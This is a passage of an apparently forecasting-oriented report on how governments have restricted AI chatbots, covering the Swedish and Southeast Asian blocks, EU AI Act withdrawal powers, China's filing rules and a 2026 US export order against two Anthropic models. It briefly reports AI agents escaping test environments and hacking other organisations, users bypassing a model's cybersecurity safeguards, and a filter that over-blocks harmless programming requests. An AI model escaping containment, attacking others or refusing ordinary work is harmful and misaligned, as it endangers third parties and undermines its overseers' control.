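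Sweden's October 2026 measure was much narrower, although headlines said the government had blocked ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. From 26 October, staff at the Government Offices, which serve the prime minister and the ministries, could no longer open the two chatbots' websites on their work computers. Officials feared that staff would type sensitive information into services that had no data protection agreement with the government. Infobae's *Gobierno de Suecia bloqueó ChatGPT y Claude en los computadores* (2026) reports that some staff could still use the underlying models through Intric, an approved platform that runs on servers in Sweden. The Swedish tax agency had already imposed similar limits, according to Cybernews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude, citing security risks*.

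Bans on official use are weak evidence that a government will restrict public use. An employer can choose its staff's software without having a view on whether others should have it. The Swedish government, for example, told its staff to use Microsoft's Copilot instead. The restriction question on Manifold generally excludes sector rules and limits on government agencies.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

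In January 2026 Grok users were producing sexualised images of real people, including women and children, and posting them on Musk's social network X. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. They were the first countries to block it, according to the Associated Press report *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). Later that week the Philippines also ordered internet providers to block Grok (The Edge Singapore, 2026).

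Indonesia's communications ministry temporarily blocked Grok under a 2020 ministerial regulation that bars online services from containing or spreading prohibited material. ERA.id's *Imbas Konten Pornografi AI, Kemkomdigi Blokir Sementara Akses Grok* (2026) shows how routine such blocking is there. In 2025 the ministry blocked more than 2.7 million pieces of online content, about three-quarters of them related to gambling. It had also sent 61 warning letters to services that had failed to register with it, and OpenAI was among those that then registered.

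Malaysia's communications regulator first demanded safeguards from X, which replied on 7 and 9 January. The regulator rejected both replies because X relied on users to report harmful images and had not dealt with risks in Grok's design, according to Marketing-Interactive (2026). It blocked Grok on 11 January and promised to restore access once effective safeguards were in place.

All three blocks ended after X promised improvements. Malaysia and the Philippines restored Grok by the weekend of 24–25 January. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) wrongly included Indonesia, whose minister told parliament on 26 January that Grok was still blocked. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February after X gave a written commitment, and said it would keep checking whether the measures worked, according to Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised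 images* (2026). The Malaysian regulator did not say what X had changed, so outsiders could not judge how much the block had achieved.

RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, attributes the blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines to political incentives, concern for reputation and the three governments' experience of blocking websites over pornography and gambling. Indonesia and Malaysia are mostly Muslim and the Philippines mostly Catholic, but RSIS rejects religious conservatism as the explanation because other religious societies faced similar harms and did not act as forcefully. Of the factors RSIS lists, a record of blocking other platforms is the most useful to a forecaster because it can be observed in advance.

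Turkey is a borderline case. Its courts blocked at least 12 individual Grok posts on X between February 2025 and August 2026, mostly about alleged favouritism or misconduct involving officials and politicians. In September 2025 a court also ordered Grok's whole X account blocked, but nobody has enforced the order, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026).

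### How many countries have blocked a chatbot

Surfshark counted 14 government bans on leading chatbots in 13 countries up to February 2026. Nine appear to target DeepSeek, four Grok and one ChatGPT, with Italy accounting for two of the 14. Seven bans applied only to official use, and the Turkish one concerned particular posts. The other six, in five countries, applied to public use.

| Country and product | Ground | Start | End | Duration |
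|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | Privacy, no age check | 30 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | About 4 weeks |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Privacy | 30 January 2025 | None set | Open-ended |
| South Korea, DeepSeek (new downloads only) | Privacy | Mid-February 2025 | Late April 2025 | About 10 weeks |
| Indonesia, Grok | Sexualised images | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | About 3 weeks |
| Malaysia, Grok | Sexualised images | 11 January 2026 | By 25 January 2026 | About 2 weeks |
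| Philippines, Grok | Sexualised images | Mid-January 2026 | By 25 January 2026 | Under 2 weeks |

China would be a sixth country, because its national firewall blocks ChatGPT as part of a wider exclusion of foreign models. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) examined two weeks of connection tests from 74 countries in April 2026 and found ChatGPT fully blocked only in China, where every test of the site failed. The report also found "interference" in 12 more countries, but this is much weaker evidence of a block. In Russia, for example, only 4–8% of tests of Western AI services showed anomalies, and ordinary network faults can cause some of those.

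Governments can also block a chatbot incidentally. X includes a version of Grok, so a country that blocks X also blocks that version. Surfshark found at least 16 restrictions on X since Grok's launch, in countries including Brazil, Pakistan and Tanzania. Counting them as AI restrictions would be misleading, since those governments were acting against a social network.

More countries lack ChatGPT because OpenAI chooses not to serve them than because their governments block it. OpenAI's list of supported places omits at least 40 countries and territories, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Hong Kong. Voidly's *AI is blocked two ways* (2026) explains the technical difference. In a state block, the network drops the connection before it reaches the company. When a company refuses to serve a country, the connection usually goes through and the company turns the user away, often because of US sanctions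 or export controls. Lists of countries "where ChatGPT is banned" tend to combine the two, so they greatly overstate the number of government bans.

A company's refusal can affect more people than a government's block. CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все. Claude перекрывает доступ к ИИ для компаний* (2026) reported that Anthropic tightened its rules from 12 November 2026 to bar firms under Russian control from using Claude, even from offices abroad. Anthropic called this a clarification of existing policy. The Russian firm MWS AI estimated that about nine in ten active Russian accounts had run into restrictions by 1 December, according to CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026). The headline overstates how many lost access, because the estimate includes users whom Anthropic only asked to prove their identity. The practical difference may be small, since fewer than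 5% of those users passed the check. No government ordered these measures, and they would not count under either forecasting question.

Companies sometimes delay a chatbot under regulatory pressure even though no regulator has banned it. In 2023, Google postponed the EU launch of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, after the Irish privacy regulator raised concerns.

### Grounds, speed and duration

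Regulators restricted public use over privacy or sexual content, and official use mainly over data security. None of the six restrictions on public use was based on a claim that the model was too capable, and none needed a new law. They are therefore weak evidence of how governments would respond to a dangerous advance in AI, but they do show that a regulator can act within days under existing powers. Italy ordered its block on ChatGPT ten days after the data breach, and its block on DeepSeek within hours of the company's reply.

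The median duration of the six measures is about three and a half weeks, midway between Indonesia's three weeks and the four weeks of Italy's ChatGPT block. This treats Italy's DeepSeek order as the longest, so its exact length does not affect the median, but leaving it out lowers the median to three weeks. Most of the blocks were short because regulators asked for changes the companies could make quickly, such as privacy notices and filters, and the companies wanted their users back. DeepSeek's dispute with Italy suggests that a block can last much longer when the company rejects the regulator's authority.

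No government is known to have newly blocked a leading chatbot for the general public between 1 July and 6 December 2026. The US order on DeepSeek and the Swedish measure concern official use, and the Turkish court decision in August covered two posts. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI could restrict ChatGPT in that state, as *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026) discusses, but this would not be a national block.

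Five countries have blocked a chatbot in the four years since ChatGPT's release, a rate of about 0.6% per country per year, or roughly half the rate for e-cigarette bans. But the countries did not act independently. Their six measures came in three bursts, in March 2023, early 2025 and January 2026, each set off by a problem with one product. Three bursts in 48 months imply about a 5% chance that another begins in the last 26 days of 2026. Even if one does, a block on one chatbot might not meet the terms of the restriction question.

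## Standing legal controls in the European Union and China

The regulators who blocked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok used laws on privacy and online content. The European Union and China also have laws written specifically for AI, which let regulators take a leading model off the market without new legislation. By 6 December 2026, the European Commission had used its powers over such models only to talk to companies and ask them for information. Chinese regulators had accepted more than a thousand AI services from companies that followed their rules, while the leading American models remained shut out.

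### What the EU prohibits

The EU's AI Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has prohibited a short list of specific uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Companies may not offer AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, exploits their age or disability, or scores them on their social behaviour. Employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may build a face-recognition database by scraping photographs from the internet.

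The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A general-purpose chatbot that wasn't designed for this purpose still falls under the prohibitions if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without major technical changes and the company has no reasonable safeguards against this. Grok would have been an obvious candidate in January 2026. But a company can comply by adding effective filters and, according to the preamble, may continue developing the underlying ability to generate images.

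### Duties on general-purpose models

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the possibility of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

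The Act requires a developer to tell the European Commission when it knows it is building one of the most advanced models. This requirement is milder than a licensing system because the developer doesn't need permission to release the model.

The Commission could not enforce any of these duties until 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The later date applies to few of today's advanced models, because the leading developers have replaced most of the models they had then.

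### How the Commission could withdraw a model

The power to remove a model is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a company restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office does the work, and in an ordinary case it would probably proceed as follows:

1. The Office holds technical talks with the company. It calls these its first tool of choice and turns to formal powers when they are not enough.
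2. It sends a formal request for documents and information.
3. It evaluates the model, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, as Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* sets out. The Office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the source code and the weights. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would show what the testers did.
4. It opens a "structured dialogue". If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.
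5. It requests the withdrawal.
6. If the company refuses, the Commission sends it preliminary findings, waits at least 21 days for a reply and may then impose a fine.

The Office could skip some of these steps. Under Article 93, it may order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but it may order a withdrawal without an evaluation. In practice the Commission would want one anyway, since it would have to defend its decision in court.

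The rules set no overall deadline, so the length of a withdrawal has to be estimated from comparable cases. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, considers the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the closest precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also has fewer people than the platform team had. Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An ordinary withdrawal would therefore probably take most of a year, and longer if the company fought it.

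The Commission can request a measure, but it can't switch off a model on an American server, and its main sanction against a company that refuses is a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article applies this cap to every kind of breach, although Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for withholding information. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion. Few companies would refuse and risk a fine that large, although they could ask the EU's Court of Justice to reduce or cancel it.

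A much faster procedure is also available under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the AI Act makes the matter urgent. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. Companies normally have a right to be heard first under product-safety rules, which the AI Act's preamble, as reproduced by Springlex, extends to them. Those rules allow at least ten working days but make an exception for urgent cases, so on paper the Commission could act within days.

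A company could challenge the legal basis for such an order. Articles 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. Parliament and the member states asked the Commission to write detailed procedures for imposing fines, and the company could argue that a power to stop a model goes beyond that task. Nobody has tested this argument because the Commission has not yet issued such an order.

The Commission can also act against products built on AI models. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave the AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and of AI built into the largest platforms, such as Grok on X. The Office can withdraw or recall such a system, and can penalise a company that ignores its orders by up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. But it must first find a breach of the rules on AI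 systems, and the most demanding rules do not apply yet.

### The rules that the EU postponed

Those postponed rules cover "high-risk" AI. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, were due to start on 2 August 2027 and now start on 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also gave makers of generative AI that was already on the market until 2 December 2026, four months longer than before, to mark its output as artificial.

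The stated reasons for postponing the high-risk rules are administrative. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would check it. According to the preamble, keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs without justification. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and Parliament and the member states adopted them on 8 July 2026, less than four weeks before the first of the original deadlines. Even a change that legislators wanted urgently took about eight months, so a new EU law against advanced AI in December 2026 is practically impossible.

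The legislators kept the powers over general-purpose models on schedule. Their postponement of other rules shows that they were reluctant to burden ordinary businesses, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat a handful of frontier developers.

### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission may soon make its first serious use of these powers. On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the proceedings could start in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

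The Commission took more than a month to gather information for the inquiry, even though the case had alarmed the commissioner in charge. It convened its scientific panel on 9 October and contacted the companies that month. It sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

The companies have a plausible defence because the AI Act largely exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Another clause exempts testing before release. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October that some lawyers conclude the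 Act does not apply to a model still in testing.

A Commission official gave Punto Informatico a narrower reading, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Two passages in the Act support this reading. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and the exemption for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions". But a company can answer that the duty to assess risks covers only models that meet the definition, which an unreleased research model does not. It can also answer that an accidental escape is not a real-world test, since nobody meant the model to leave the laboratory. The defence would be much weaker for a model that was already on sale when the incident happened.

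Opening formal proceedings would not restrict either company's models. It would be a step towards a fine, the only penalty Bloomberg mentions. If the Commission sent preliminary findings on 7 December, the companies would have until at least 28 December to reply, so even a fine in 2026 is very unlikely. The regulation lets the Commission use its emergency power before opening proceedings, so it could have done so at any time since August. It left the models on sale, which suggests that it does not consider them an urgent danger to the public.

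### China's filing system

In China, a company must satisfy the regulator before it launches a public chatbot. The central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) have applied since 15 August 2023 to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public on the mainland. They do not cover research or internal use, so a laboratory can train a model of any size without filing under them.

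In China, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing. According to Sabio's guide for foreign companies, *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), a company that trains, refines or hosts its own model must file with the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, while an app that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler registration with the local authorities.

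The assessment mostly concerns content. Under rules in force since November 2025, a company must check that at least 96% of its training material is "safe", and its chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the test questions that could draw an unwanted answer. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in 24.kg's *Китай ужесточил регулирование искусственного интеллекта*. Unsafe material includes violence, discrimination and calls to subvert the state. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the rules, so the leading developers presumably knew they could meet them.

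After a service launches, the authorities can warn the company or order it to make corrections. If the company refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The measures set no capability threshold for suspension and require no finding of systemic risk, so officials have wide discretion.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Sabio gives 988 filings for the end of June, so the regulator accepted about two a day over the next four months. The 1,245 figure counts services, not models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

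The registry is also a poor record of the most advanced models. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 filings and found that they list model families rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share one entry. A company can therefore release a far more capable successor without a new publicly visible filing.

### Whether filing is a heavy restriction

China's filing requirement for AI models has not prevented their widespread use. The number of people using generative AI in China rose from 602 million at the end of 2025 to more than 700 million, about half the population, in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026).

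The count of filings is weaker evidence than the number of users, because the regulator publishes only the filings it approves. Outsiders don't know how many companies it turned away, or how many gave up before applying. Manifold's restriction question lists forcing developers to "substantially modify" their models as an example of heavy restriction. Chinese developers do train their chatbots to avoid political subjects, but counting this as substantial modification stretches the criterion too far, because a chatbot that won't discuss the Tiananmen massacre can still write code for hundreds of millions of people.

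The measures do not bar foreign models by name, but they let the regulator have other agencies take "technical measures" against non-compliant services from abroad, which in practice means blocking them. A foreign company that wants to comply needs a Chinese operating entity, and Sabio warns that the company's model or hosting arrangement may make filing impossible. The leading American developers refuse to serve mainland China, so it is unclear how many of their models would pass if they applied.

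A foreign brand can complete China's filing process for generative AI services. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) carries a 9 November headline reporting that Apple's AI features had completed filing for tablets and laptops. It does not name the model behind them, so it is not evidence that an American model passed.

For someone in Shanghai who wants to use Claude, this exclusion works much like a ban. But it is years old and China has capable models of its own, so a forecaster should treat it as background and not as a new restriction on advanced AI.

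### New Chinese limits in 2026

China's newer rules add conditions for particular services and for exports. In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate a human companion, summarised in *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026). A provider would have to remind users to take a break after two hours, obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a child, and complete a new security assessment on reaching a million registered users. The regulator listed one such service among the new filings for September and October 2026, so companies can still launch them.

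China's export proposal could matter more. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed export limits on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The limits would ban some exports outright, including models trained on what China classes as "core data" and AI agents for highly sensitive settings such as defence, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

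Other advanced models would need an export licence, which would cover their weights as well as unpublished code and training methods. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would fall under this rule if it met any one of three tests:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it. No Chinese model had reached this level by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
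- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four recent Chinese models do, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures, such as overall performance or volume of use. The draft does not specify whose ranking counts, so officials could apply this test to almost any successful model.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so developers have a reason to release their open-weight models before the rules become final. Comments closed on 15 November, and the proposal was still a draft on 20 November, according to Akin. But exporters have had to register since 16 October. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this interim requirement in earlier revisions of the list.

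If the ministries adopted the draft and then refused licences, people outside China could lose access to future versions of the best open-weight models, while people in China could keep using them. Whether this would count as a heavy restriction depends on the disputed sentence about exports in the restriction question, and the issue may not arise before 2027.

### Powers that regulators have barely used

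Neither the EU nor China appears to have used its AI law to withdraw a leading model that was lawfully on its market. The EU is more likely to do so openly, because its procedures require a written decision, which journalists would report within hours. China's regulator can restrict AI by doing nothing, since a service cannot launch without a filing. Outsiders might notice only that the published lists had stopped growing. Those lists have lately come out every two months, so the next one would probably not appear until January 2027. A quiet slowdown in approvals would not count under the restriction question, which requires an official announcement.

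A Commission order to withdraw a model would bind the company in all 27 EU member states. Most readers would probably accept that as enough, but a strict reader could object that the EU is not a country and that the order concerned a single company. The enacted-law question would be harder to satisfy, because an order under an existing law is not a new statute.

Only an interim order could take a model off the EU market before 31 December. To issue one, the Commission would have to use an untested power against an American company while President Trump is already accusing the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. It would probably do so only after a new, much more serious incident.

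## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

The United States has no AI statute like the EU's, but in June 2026 its Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of the world's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

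### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had already spent months in conflict with another part of the government, the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

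On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

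In procurement law, a supply chain risk is the danger that someone will sabotage or tamper with a product the government relies on. The formal letters are dated 3 March. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received such a designation before. Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

Anthropic won in California, where the statute at issue concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The judge blocked the designation on 26 March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising them.

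Anthropic lost in Washington, D.C., where a federal appeals court ruled on 25 September, by two votes to one, that the company had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The second statute covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that bad intent was not necessary. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026), she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for a US company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported on 13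 November that Anthropic has challenged the ruling, but the second designation stands for now.

The public could use Claude throughout this dispute. The surviving designation restricts what the Pentagon and its contractors use for defence work, much like the American orders barring DeepSeek from official devices. Hegseth's announcement of 27 February would have gone much further by requiring any firm that sold to the military to drop Claude, even for unrelated work. The California judge found that he had no legal power to impose that requirement.

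### Release and shutdown

The June order concerned a different issue, the ability of new models to find and exploit software flaws. On 7 April Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos, which it withheld from general release and offered to selected organisations for defensive security work, under the name Project Glasswing. No government required the company to restrict Mythos. Anthropic briefed senior officials beforehand, and on 17 April Amodei discussed possible collaboration with the White House. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA were using Mythos around the same time, although the president had ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products less than two months earlier.

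On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Within three days the government learned of a US company's report that users could bypass Fable's safeguards.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and wrote the letter only when that failed. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, likewise said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic did not mention such a request in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other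 public models could do the same things without a bypass.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by News Times, quotes the wording. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties.

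The letter did not bar American citizens or permanent residents from using the models. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for all users that night. Customers lost the newest versions of Claude but could still use the older ones.

### The terms on which the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards were now in place to let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The exemption covered foreign staff at both the partners and Anthropic. The restriction on Fable 5, the public version, lasted four more days.

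| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Lutnick set out the terms in a letter of 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

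- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic published a longer list of promises in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Government partners would get early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and could test its safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic would also tell officials about significant bypasses, set aside computing power for government research and help write a voluntary standard for the industry. It had already trained a new filter, which it says stops the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than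 before.

Anthropic's promises about future models may be the most lasting result of the episode. To get its product back online, Anthropic gave officials a role in the release of models it had not yet built, and Lutnick kept the means to enforce the agreement. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

### Whether using a model is an export

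US export law also applies to some transfers within the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Russian colleague in the same office, this counts as a "deemed export" to Russia. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

BIS normally announces its controls publicly, but it can also send an is-informed letter, a non-public notice that one company now needs an export licence. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters often come before a broader public rule.

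Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk in the letter but gave no facts to support it.

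In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models' offensive abilities gives the concern some basis. But the order required a licence for every foreigner in the world, whether a programmer in Toronto or a Russian intelligence officer, and the firm found no precedent for expanding a rule about particular countries in this way.

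According to Mayer Brown, the order was also the first time Commerce had controlled a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code. The Biden administration had put the weights of advanced models under export control in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. The new order treated the model as "technology", which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick did not identify that item.

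It is even less clear that a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. The user types a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its members did not think BIS already had it.

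Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines how Commerce might defend itself. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce could point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But the EAR has long excluded a similar case from deemed exports. A foreigner in the United States may receive a program's object code, its machine-readable form, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

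Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a different argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. If a model's answer would help someone develop a controlled cyberweapon, the answer itself might count as controlled technology. This would support a ban on certain answers, but it is harder to see how it supports a ban on the whole model unless the filters do not work. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they did. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not their answers.

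The EAR exempts software that has already been widely disseminated, which creates a problem for Commerce. If using Fable gives a person its technology, Anthropic had arguably given that technology to the public three days before the letter came, and if it doesn't, there was no export to control. A court might still have rejected both conclusions, since Anthropic never let anyone download the model.

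Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote that on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The Harvard essay, which draws on the published text, describes the legal backing as novel and uncertain. Based on the arguments so far, Commerce would probably have found it harder to defend its control over ordinary users than over Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom work directly with the weights.

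### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion employs Canadian developers in Canada, and it said losing Fable had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, feared that the government could impose the same restrictions on another developer, such as OpenAI. Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use Fable and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

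Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials". Under US sanctions law, the president may not block trade in such materials, which include books and films. This exemption reflects First Amendment values. But Lutnick had relied on export law, which has no identical exemption, so Legion would probably have had to argue from the Constitution itself or from the EAR's exception for widely disseminated software.

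*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026), published on 7 July, reports that Legion dropped its case within days of the order's end, before a judge could decide it. The First Amendment rulings in Anthropic's own two cases concern the supply chain designations, so they do not settle whether access to a model is protected speech. Commerce can therefore send another such letter with no existing court decision against it, though a company that receives one can use every argument that Legion left untested.

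On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard and whether more letters would follow. They also asked whether the Commerce Department had carried out the interagency review and public notice that they read ECRA as requiring before the department can control an emerging technology.

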